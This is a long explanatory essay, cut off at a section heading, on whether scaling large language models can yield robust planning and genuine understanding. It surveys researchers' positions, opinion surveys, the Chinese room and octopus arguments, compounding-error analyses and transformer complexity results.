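# Whether scaling language models can yield robust planning and genuine understanding

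## The question, its terms and the main positions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a few years, such models have gone from writing passable paragraphs to writing software and solving olympiad mathematics, largely because developers scaled them up with more data, more computing power and more rounds of training. Researchers disagree about how far scaling can go. Some expect it to produce systems that plan reliably and understand what they are talking about. Others think this requires something that scaling cannot supply, though they differ on what that is.

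Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "scaling" and "understanding". Both words are hard to define without knowing roughly how the systems work.

### How the systems work

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which may be words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then repeatedly mixes in information from the tokens before it, so the numbers for "bat" no longer represent features of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

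Training raises the probability that the network gives to real text. At each position the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that followed. A p of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a p of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers adjust the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the average penalty. This objective has no term for truth, plans or the world, and sceptics infer that the trained network must be relying on memorised patterns. Keller and Eisenmann think this inference rests on a misconception about optimisation, since meeting a simple objective can require complicated machinery. Further training on sample instructions and on human ratings of the model's answers then turns the text predictor into an assistant.

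Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on another training stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model writes many long attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. Attempts that end in a right answer earn a reward, whether or not they resemble what a human would have written, and the update makes their tokens more probable. An LLM that has learned this way to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering is called a reasoning model. The claim that an LLM only imitates its training text was fair for a 2020 model but needs at least some amendment for a 2026 one. Sceptics can reply that the attempts still come from a model trained to imitate text, and that reward can only strengthen what the model sometimes produces already.

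An agent is a language model run in a loop by surrounding software, called the harness. The model receives a goal and writes an action, such as a command to run a program. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing the next action. The harness also carries memory, tools and instructions from one step to the next. The model's parameters usually stay fixed during a task, so anything the agent learns must be stored in the text or in files that the harness keeps.

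### What counts as scaling

In 2020 "scaling" had a fairly exact meaning. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, had found that a language model's average loss in predicting the next token falls as a smooth power law in model size, data and computing power. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so ten times the computing power lowered the loss by roughly 11%. This relationship covers text prediction but does not specify which abilities appear at which loss, so people who extrapolated from it to planning or understanding were making a further assumption.

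The term "scaling" now also covers reinforcement learning, where developers increase the number of problems and attempts, and the computing power a model uses while it answers, by writing longer chains of reasoning or trying several and picking one. Giving a model a harness with tools is different from scaling it. If an agent passes its problem to a search program and reports the result, the search program did the planning, although knowing when to call it is also a skill.

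People who disagree about scaling can therefore see the same agent's success as support for their own view. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure neural networks, argued in July 2025 that models which call code interpreters are hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, an approach he had been recommending. Someone at a laboratory would probably call the same system a scaled LLM with a tool attached. If scaling means only larger pretraining, the doubters of 2022 may have been right, but this may matter less than they supposed because developers went on to do more than enlarge pretraining. The broad definition, which includes all three kinds of computing power and counts the harness separately, is closer to what the laboratories are betting on.

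### Planning, robustness and world models

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. In one example, block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but leaves A at the bottom of the stack. The plan that works starts by moving C to the table, which achieves no part of the goal, and then puts B on C and A on B.

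Researchers write such planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which they specify what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A classical planner, a search program that does not learn from text, uses this description to look for a plan. A much simpler program can check any proposed plan step by step, which is one reason researchers like planning as a test.

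A skill is robust if it holds up when someone rewords the problem, enlarges it, makes it unfamiliar or moves it into the real world. High scores do not guarantee robustness, partly because of contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that they are excellent on difficult benchmarks but poor at some basic tasks and unreliable with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Abilities can remain uneven in this way even if all of them improve.

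"World model" has no agreed definition. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, use the prevailing definition, an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Such a representation lets a system predict an action's effects before taking it, which is most of what planning requires. LeCun uses the phrase for a system that learns to predict the physical world. Someone who denies that LLMs are world models in LeCun's sense may still accept that an LLM contains a world model in the prevailing sense.

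### Three senses of understanding

A system understands a subject in the competence sense if it reliably gets things right, even in unusual cases. The organisation sense also requires the system to represent the relevant facts and use them to produce its answers. Meeting both conditions is not enough for understanding in the grounding sense, because words have meaning for a system only if experience or awareness connects them to things.

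A classical planner shows that a system can plan reliably without any experience of the things it plans about. Within its small domain, it finds a plan for building the tower every time, and it represents every state and action explicitly. Yet replacing the word "block" with "x17" throughout the description would change nothing about its work, because it has no experience of blocks. Someone could accept this and still be happy to use it to route delivery vans.

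A system can also have internal organisation, such as a world model, but lack the competence to explain what it predicts. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer, built of falling dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. A system that tracks every domino could correctly predict that with 641 dominoes in the input stretch, the line that signals a divisor never falls. Asked why, it could only point to neighbouring dominoes that did not fall either. The explanation is that 641 is prime, but the simulation does not represent primality. One could add "641 is prime" to the world model as another state, but Gupta and Pruthi object that a framework which can absorb anything in this way explains less and becomes hard to refute. They conclude that finding a world model inside an AI model would not settle whether it understands, though they do not claim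 that AI models cannot understand. That seems right, and the finding could still count as partial evidence.

### Who holds what

Critics of scaling object for different reasons. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led Meta's AI research for 12 years, objects to relying on text as training data. In February 2025 he said that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for a company that builds world models. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that he repeated the point in Paris in July 2026, saying that LLMs are useful but that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online.

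Marcus objects to the architecture of language models. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that networks which learn statistical regularities will stay unreliable until engineers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. He claimed vindication in 2025, which makes his position harder to test, since successes with tools now count in its favour.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, wants guarantees that plans are correct. In a March 2024 article, he argued that LLMs retrieve approximate plans and do not reason their way to correct ones, though they are good at generating ideas for a separate checker to test. A year later, he co-chaired the reasoning chapter of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The chapter calls the results of LLM reasoning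 "quite remarkable" but describes the reasoning itself as only plausible, with no assurance that it is correct. Any score short of perfect leaves this objection at least partly unanswered, but human planners can't guarantee correct plans either.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning relates form to something outside language. Their objection is about grounding, so better planning scores would not answer it.

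François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a system copes with novelty, distinguishes skill from intelligence, since a system may have many skills and still be bad at acquiring a new one. In 2024 he made his best-known remark on LLMs, which *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports as a claim that the industry's fixation on them had set progress back by five to ten years. His view of the systems changed in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on his puzzles and he called it a genuine breakthrough. He still thought plain scaling was not enough, adding that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same result.

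On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton has had the most visible change of mind. He long thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, on leaving Google, he said he no longer thought so, and that October he told an American television interviewer that the models do understand. He argues that predicting the next word well requires understanding the sentence.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had avoided the question of whether LLMs understand the world as unscientific, since no agreed test separates understanding from its appearance. In August 2023 he wrote that LLMs build complex enough models of the world for him to say that they understand it to some extent. He is an optimist only on this narrower point, because his claim is about how LLMs organise what they learn and doesn't commit him to predicting that scaling will produce robust planning and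 genuine understanding.

The heads of the laboratories speak mostly of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In February 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave 2026 as the earliest date. By July 2026 discussion had moved on to automating AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to doing so. If they succeed, and an LLM invents whatever LLMs now lack, it will be hard to say whether the supporters or the critics of scaling were right.

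Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped establish scaling as a strategy, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was over and that progress again depended on research, "just with big computers".

All of these people have reputations at stake and several have companies, so it makes sense to ask what less famous people think as well.

### How opinion divides

The best and oldest survey on understanding is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). It polled researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Its results cover 327 people who had each co-written at least two recent papers in the field, about 5% of those who qualified.

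| Statement, in brief | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Some model with access to images, sensors and the like could do so | 67% |
| Text-only tests can in principle measure how well a model understands | 36% |
| Scaled-up existing techniques will suffice for any important problem in the field | 17% |

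The 51% agreed that "some" model "could" understand language, but journalists and researchers often cite the figure as if half the field thought the models of 2022 already did. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the field should adopt. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, more likely because respondents defined the word differently than because they had seen such different models. The 17% agreement on scaling depends on the strong word "any" in the statement, but it was still far below the 47% that respondents had predicted on average.

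On scaling, most people now cite the survey that accompanied the March 2025 AAAI report. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the survey as finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune read this as majority support for LeCun, which is roughly fair, since "current AI approaches" includes LLMs and much else. The Decoder lists the shortcomings the report's panel had in mind, including weak long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past episodes.

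The 76% figure is less reliable than it looks. The survey had 475 respondents, two-thirds of them academics and about a fifth students, and they could choose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% is probably based on fewer than 475 answers. The respondents also leaned towards older methods. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. Some respondents will have counted these models as a current approach, while others had presumably barely used one.

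Surveys published since then do not update the figure. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 replies from AI researchers, a far larger sample, but they collected them in June and July 2024 and report on worries, with 5% naming hype as their chief one. They also distrust asking experts for predictions, which they think hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary. The forecasts give them some support. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues, who had three language models do most of the drafting, treated a 2023 survey by other researchers as the latest large one. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is the time it takes to deploy a technology, but the gap seems too long for deployment alone to explain. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same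 milestone can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

The most recent collective verdict, from November 2026, is a panel's judgement rather than a poll. Stanford's AI100 study, which reports periodically on the state of the field, holds that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. Four months earlier, the laboratory employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about the opposite. The signatories were self-selected, and many have a financial stake in the outcome, but they had also seen models that the public had not.

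## Philosophical arguments about meaning and understanding

Surveys cannot show whether a language model could understand what it writes, and some philosophers think no experiment could either. Their arguments are older than today's models. The best known dates from 1980, when a language program was impressive if it could answer questions about a visit to a restaurant.

### The Chinese room

Roger Schank's group at Yale had built a program that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, it could answer that he had not eaten it. Enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) disagreed in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he can identify only by their shapes. People outside pass in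 questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes characters back. In time nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, though he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running a program can produce understanding, then there is some program for Chinese that makes anything running it understand Chinese.
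2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program cannot, by itself, produce understanding.

Programs respond only to the shapes of symbols (syntax), and Searle also drew the broader conclusion that syntax alone could never be enough for meaning (semantics).

An LLM counts as a program in this sense, although nobody wrote its rules by hand. Someone with a pencil could in principle do all its arithmetic. At one operation a second, they would need about 60,000 years per token for a model that used a trillion parameters for every token, and they would not learn what a hamburger was. Some critics think this slowness is the problem with the argument, because nobody has reliable intuitions about a process that slow. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow and concludes that light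 cannot be electromagnetic.

The most common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. It grants that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but attributes understanding to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

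But even if Searle memorised the program, any understanding it produced might not be his. The philosopher David Cole imagined the people outside asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's and would not draw on his memories. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone else, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is little evidence that no one there understands it. This objection to Searle's inference seems right, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system does understand. Searle complained that his opponents were assuming what they had to prove. He added that by their standard his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

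The outcome of this exchange does not bear on scaling in particular. If Searle is right, his conclusion applies to every program, including LeCun's world models, Marcus's hybrids and classical planners, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them to an LLM.

### The lookup-table machine

A year later another American philosopher, Ned Block, asked in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* whether sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. For consistency, they write that side's replies as Block's Aunt Bertha might give them. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line, until the hour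 is up.

1. The machine would reply sensibly to anything a tester typed.
2. It only looks up replies that its programmers thought of, so it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. So replying sensibly to every possible input is not enough for intelligence. How the system produces its replies matters too.

One objection to Block's lookup-table machine is that nobody could build it. Block roughly estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that people can exchange 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block replied that he was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

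Block was entitled to that reply, but it means that an LLM cannot be a machine of this kind. There are about a thousand times more possible opening sentences than parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so the model has to compress, using the same parameters for many different inputs. Block foresaw that someone might therefore define intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly without an exponentially growing table. He pointed out that accepting this definition means conceding his main claim, that intelligence depends on what happens inside the machine, but the concession seems worth making.

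It is less clear what compression proves. Block described a simpler fake that combined a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program ELIZA. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. It took about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought such a hybrid might match most people in a long test, partly because people get bored and stop paying attention. The other extreme was a machine equipped with general methods of learning and problem solving, whose intelligence he would count as its own. An LLM could fall anywhere between the two, and finding out where requires investigation.

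In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. A model that reproduces a solution from its training data is in much the same position, which is why benchmark contamination matters.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) chose a narrower target than Searle in *Climbing towards NLU*, addressing only systems that learn from text alone. Their argument depends heavily on their definition of meaning, which the blogger segyges singles out for criticism in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*.

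1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language.
2. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions or the things they concern.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story that *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* retells. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, talk by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander meets an angry bear, reports having some sticks and asks for help. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller expected it to be unable to give useful advice.

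One reply is that speakers do not have to fix the reference of their words for themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. LLMs learn from text written by people who had dealings with elms, so perhaps their words inherit this reference. But a parrot's "elm" presumably doesn't, and philosophers disagree about what distinguishes a member of the community from something that only repeats its words. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that LLMs' words refer to things, which is much less than understanding, since Putnam could refer to elms without being able to identify one.

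A different reply appeals to the structure of the text. In a simple substitution cipher, where each letter stands for another, a couple of dozen letters of English usually leave only one sensible solution. A very large body of text might likewise leave few ways of matching words to the world. But a codebreaker already knows English, which weakens the analogy. The reply is strongest for subjects such as arithmetic, where most of what there is to know is how the terms relate to each other, and weaker for physical objects such as coconuts.

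Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction about arithmetic. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes their claim that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM". OpenAI's GPT-3, a pure language model described a few weeks before their conference, could already add two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few examples. Today's chatbots can also discuss bears at length, though they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had only two islanders' conversations to learn from.

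### Images, tools and action

Many leading models no longer learn from text alone. Keller and Eisenmann note that they also process images, audio and sometimes video. Agents run programs and read the results, and reinforcement learning rewards code that passes its tests. Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems trained on form, so it does not apply to these models as it stands. Its defenders can reply that text still supplies most of what the models learn and that captioned photographs are a poor substitute for direct experience of the world. They may be right, but the argument does not establish how much contact with the world would be enough.

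Searle's Chinese room argument also applies to AI with cameras and a robot body. His critics had proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, and he answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man in the room would follow more rules without knowing that some of the symbols came from a camera or that his replies moved the robot. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man with a rulebook is the wrong kind of link between symbols and things. Another kind might work, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which. So anyone who thinks that cameras and robot bodies will give AI real understanding has to reject Searle's argument as well as accept Bender and Koller's.

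### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is largely about poorly documented training data and the environmental and financial costs of large models. Its discussion of understanding relies on the octopus paper. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". The argument is that a model recombines sequences by probability, that this involves no intention to communicate, and that any meaning in the output therefore comes from the reader.

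*Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay on using language models in historical research, does not treat the lack of intention behind a model's output as a problem. It points out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose. This is a good defence of reading a model's output, but it does not show that the model understands anything, since ruins can be meaningful to historians without understanding anything.

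*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) makes a more direct attack. Lupyan, a psychologist, argues that using language well is what counts, and that calling LLMs parrots insults the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT every week. The appeal to users is weak, because people can take a program seriously even when it understands nothing, as Weizenbaum's secretary did with ELIZA. His small experiment is more interesting. He asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences that meant as little as possible. GPT-5 produced "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and readers rated its sentences about as meaningless as the human ones. Models trained only to predict text struggled with this task, but the ability seemed to appear after brief further training that included no examples of it. Lupyan calls the experiment informal, and it covers only one task. Still,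 it is hard to see how a system with no way of tracking meaning could avoid it on request while keeping the grammar intact.

### Whether a world model would be enough

In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, reviewed the dispute without taking a side. They define understanding, as reported by Keller and Eisenmann, as causal knowledge of concepts and of how they relate to each other, where concepts are internal models of external things and of oneself. Sceptics doubt that learning from correlations can yield this knowledge. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths, and that LLMs might have one that people lack. This is an appealing way to resolve the dispute, though it could also let everyone keep their opinion and only change the terms they use.

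If understanding consists of internal models, finding a world model inside an LLM would nearly settle whether it understands. Gupta and Pruthi's counterexamples to this view include the domino computer and a famously short proof by the mathematician Don Zagier that every prime one greater than a multiple of 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, the proof uses all the positive whole numbers x, y and z for which x² + 4yz = 13. There are three such triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z exchanges the first two and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged. In an unchanged triple, y equals z, so 4yz is the square of 2y, and 13 = 3² + 2². For larger primes, Zagier used a stranger way of pairing the triples to show that their number is always odd, so the swap must leave at least one unchanged.

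Anyone can check these steps and still wonder why Zagier thought of those triples. A world model that treats each line of the proof as a state and each inference as a transition could be used to confirm that every step is valid. It could not be used to identify the key step, explain why that step was natural to try, or outline the strategy. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad lists these abilities among the marks of understanding a proof. Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. A person can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits but miss the theory's purpose, because they don't know that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

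Their argument about world models, in the narrow sense, is convincing. But their examples are weaker evidence against LLMs than one might expect, because an LLM can at least attempt to motivate and outline a proof when asked. A fair test would use a proof that nobody has explained in writing, since explanations of Zagier's proof are easy to find online.

Keller and Eisenmann (July 2026) defend the possibility of LLM understanding against two common objections. The first is that LLMs' training goal is too simple to produce understanding. Part of their reply is a comparison with evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction yet has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Studies of a given model's internals would have to show whether anything comparable has happened there. The second objection is that if LLMs fail at a task people can do, they lack the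 ability altogether. Keller and Eisenmann answer that cognitive abilities come in degrees and vary among people too. This is a good reason not to read too much into a single failure or a single success. It would not have persuaded Searle, who accepted that understanding comes in degrees but held that computers have none.

### Which arguments an experiment could settle

Searle's argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs, because he assumes from the start that the room gives perfect answers. He even agreed that people would reasonably credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a human, until they learned that it ran on a formal program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this view has an awkward consequence, since if a system could use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand, then real understanding would be undetectable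 and irrelevant to anything we use language for. Whether the system really understood might still matter a great deal to how we ought to treat it, but would have no bearing on whether it could carry out a planning task such as routing deliveries.

Experiments also cannot refute Block's conclusion that behaviour is not enough. But researchers can investigate whether a particular LLM resembles his table by setting problems whose answers are not in the training data and by looking inside the network. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning is a philosophical choice, but their predictions about what text-only systems would never do could be tested, and the one about addition was wrong. The parrot charge is also only partly testable. An experiment can show whether a model merely stitches together sequences it has seen, but not whether it has communicative intent, if such intent requires awareness.

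Test results are therefore good evidence of competence, provided the problems are new, and weaker evidence of a model's internal organisation. They provide almost no evidence about whether a model is aware or its language is grounded in experience. Enthusiasts therefore cannot answer Searle with a benchmark score, and sceptics who would dismiss a pass as irrelevant to understanding cannot consistently cite a failure as proof that understanding is missing. Sceptics who want failures to count have to name a success that would change their minds, as Bender and Koller in effect did with the prompt "Three plus five equals".

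## Mathematical arguments about what language models can compute and learn

A mathematical proof could be stronger evidence than a test score because it would also cover models that nobody has built yet. Sceptics have offered two arguments of this kind, one about how errors accumulate over a long answer and the other about what a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, can compute. A theorem from 2025 has encouraged the other side because it implies that any sufficiently capable agent has learned a model of its world. In all three cases, people mostly disagree about whether real models satisfy the assumptions, rather than about the mathematics.

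### Compounding error

LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that each new token depends on those already written. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that each token carries some risk of a mistake that later tokens cannot correct. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of n tokens is right with probability p^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

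| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Even odds at | 99% success up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

LeCun's formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent of each other and that errors are never corrected. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors before moving on. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error in place, and the probability of success falls to 50% after 693 steps instead of 69. In general, if the model catches a fraction c of its errors, its probability of success is (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n, which still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. Checking can also introduce errors.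 If the same model wrongly changes 1% of the steps that were right, its error rate rises to 1.09%, which is higher than the 1% it would have without checking.

An agent can also repair an error long after making it. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of getting back. Its probability of being on track falls at first but levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the task is. Bugs in a program roughly fit this model, because a failing test reveals them and a later edit removes them. The model doesn't fit errors that can't be repaired, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a database.

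The argument also depends on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, a model with 99.9% accuracy per token should get a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often write more than that and still finish with the right answer, so either harmful errors are much rarer or the models recover from many of them. Both are probably true, since most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, and reasoning models often write that an approach has failed and start again. Compounding error is a serious problem where mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone, but it does not make autoregressive models unworkable in general. Errors also compound in the world models that LeCun prefers if those models predict the future one step at a time.

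### How long models can follow a plan

The same formula can support the case for scaling. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for length and find that a model with step accuracy p can complete tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps at a success rate of s. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The length of tasks that agents can finish can therefore grow rapidly even while gains on short tests slow.

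To test whether models behave as the formula predicts, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

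Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To test whether the length of the record or the errors in it were to blame, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, of which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length does some harm. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled the length well but still made more errors after seeing their own. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and another wrong sum fits a run of wrong sums. The decline is worse than LeCun's formula implies, since the formula assumes that each step is as reliable as the last.

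Qwen3 reasoning models did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may be the reason, since it rewards right answers over plausible continuations. Another possible reason is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and the models did not look back at their old answers. Telling models to check their work helped less. Gemma3 improved at first but soon filled its context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

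Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, could not get past six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, and their successors presumably do better. All four write one token at a time, so it is hard to attribute the 18-fold gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to an inherent limit of writing that way.

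Adding numbers is very different from real work, where an agent has many possible actions and often several good plans. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for such work. They also examined other researchers' records of agents failing at more realistic tasks, and estimated that errors leading to further errors contributed to about 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text game about household chores. They acknowledge that these estimates rest on judgement, but the results suggest that the effect also occurs outside arithmetic.

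### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all its input tokens at the same time. This makes training fast, but it limits a single pass to a fixed number of consecutive operations, however hard the problem. Complexity theorists have shown that one pass, at realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its gates can take majority votes of their inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

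Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, but tracking five cups as someone repeatedly swaps them probably isn't, because each swap acts on the result of the one before. The second claim depends on a widely believed conjecture. Planning requires a lot of this kind of tracking, so the limit looks serious.

But this argument concerns what happens as problems grow without limit. A network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, taking 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Longer lists always need more rounds, so no network with a fixed number of layers can handle every length. A network with a hundred layers might still have enough of them for any list a person would give it.

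Sinha and colleagues observed failures well below any such limit. A transformer with the right parameters could add a long list of numbers in one pass, but the models they tested stopped at six. They repeated the experiment with chains of 2×2 matrices. Multiplying such chains is generally believed to lie outside TC0, but a single pass can in theory easily multiply two small matrices. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two. Both failures therefore reflect what the models had learned to do without writing anything down.

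Writing intermediate steps raises the limit, because the model reads each step back and starts another pass from it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can follow the cups, or any other process with a fixed number of states. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

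This largely answers Kambhampati's objection that an LLM does the same amount of computation for every token, whereas real reasoning takes longer on harder problems. The objection was fair for models that answered immediately, but a reasoning model can do more computation by writing more tokens.

However, the result shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. The number of steps can also be impractically large. If it grows as the cube of the input's length, a 1,000-token problem could require a billion steps, which would take nearly four months at 100 tokens a second.

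### How hard planning is

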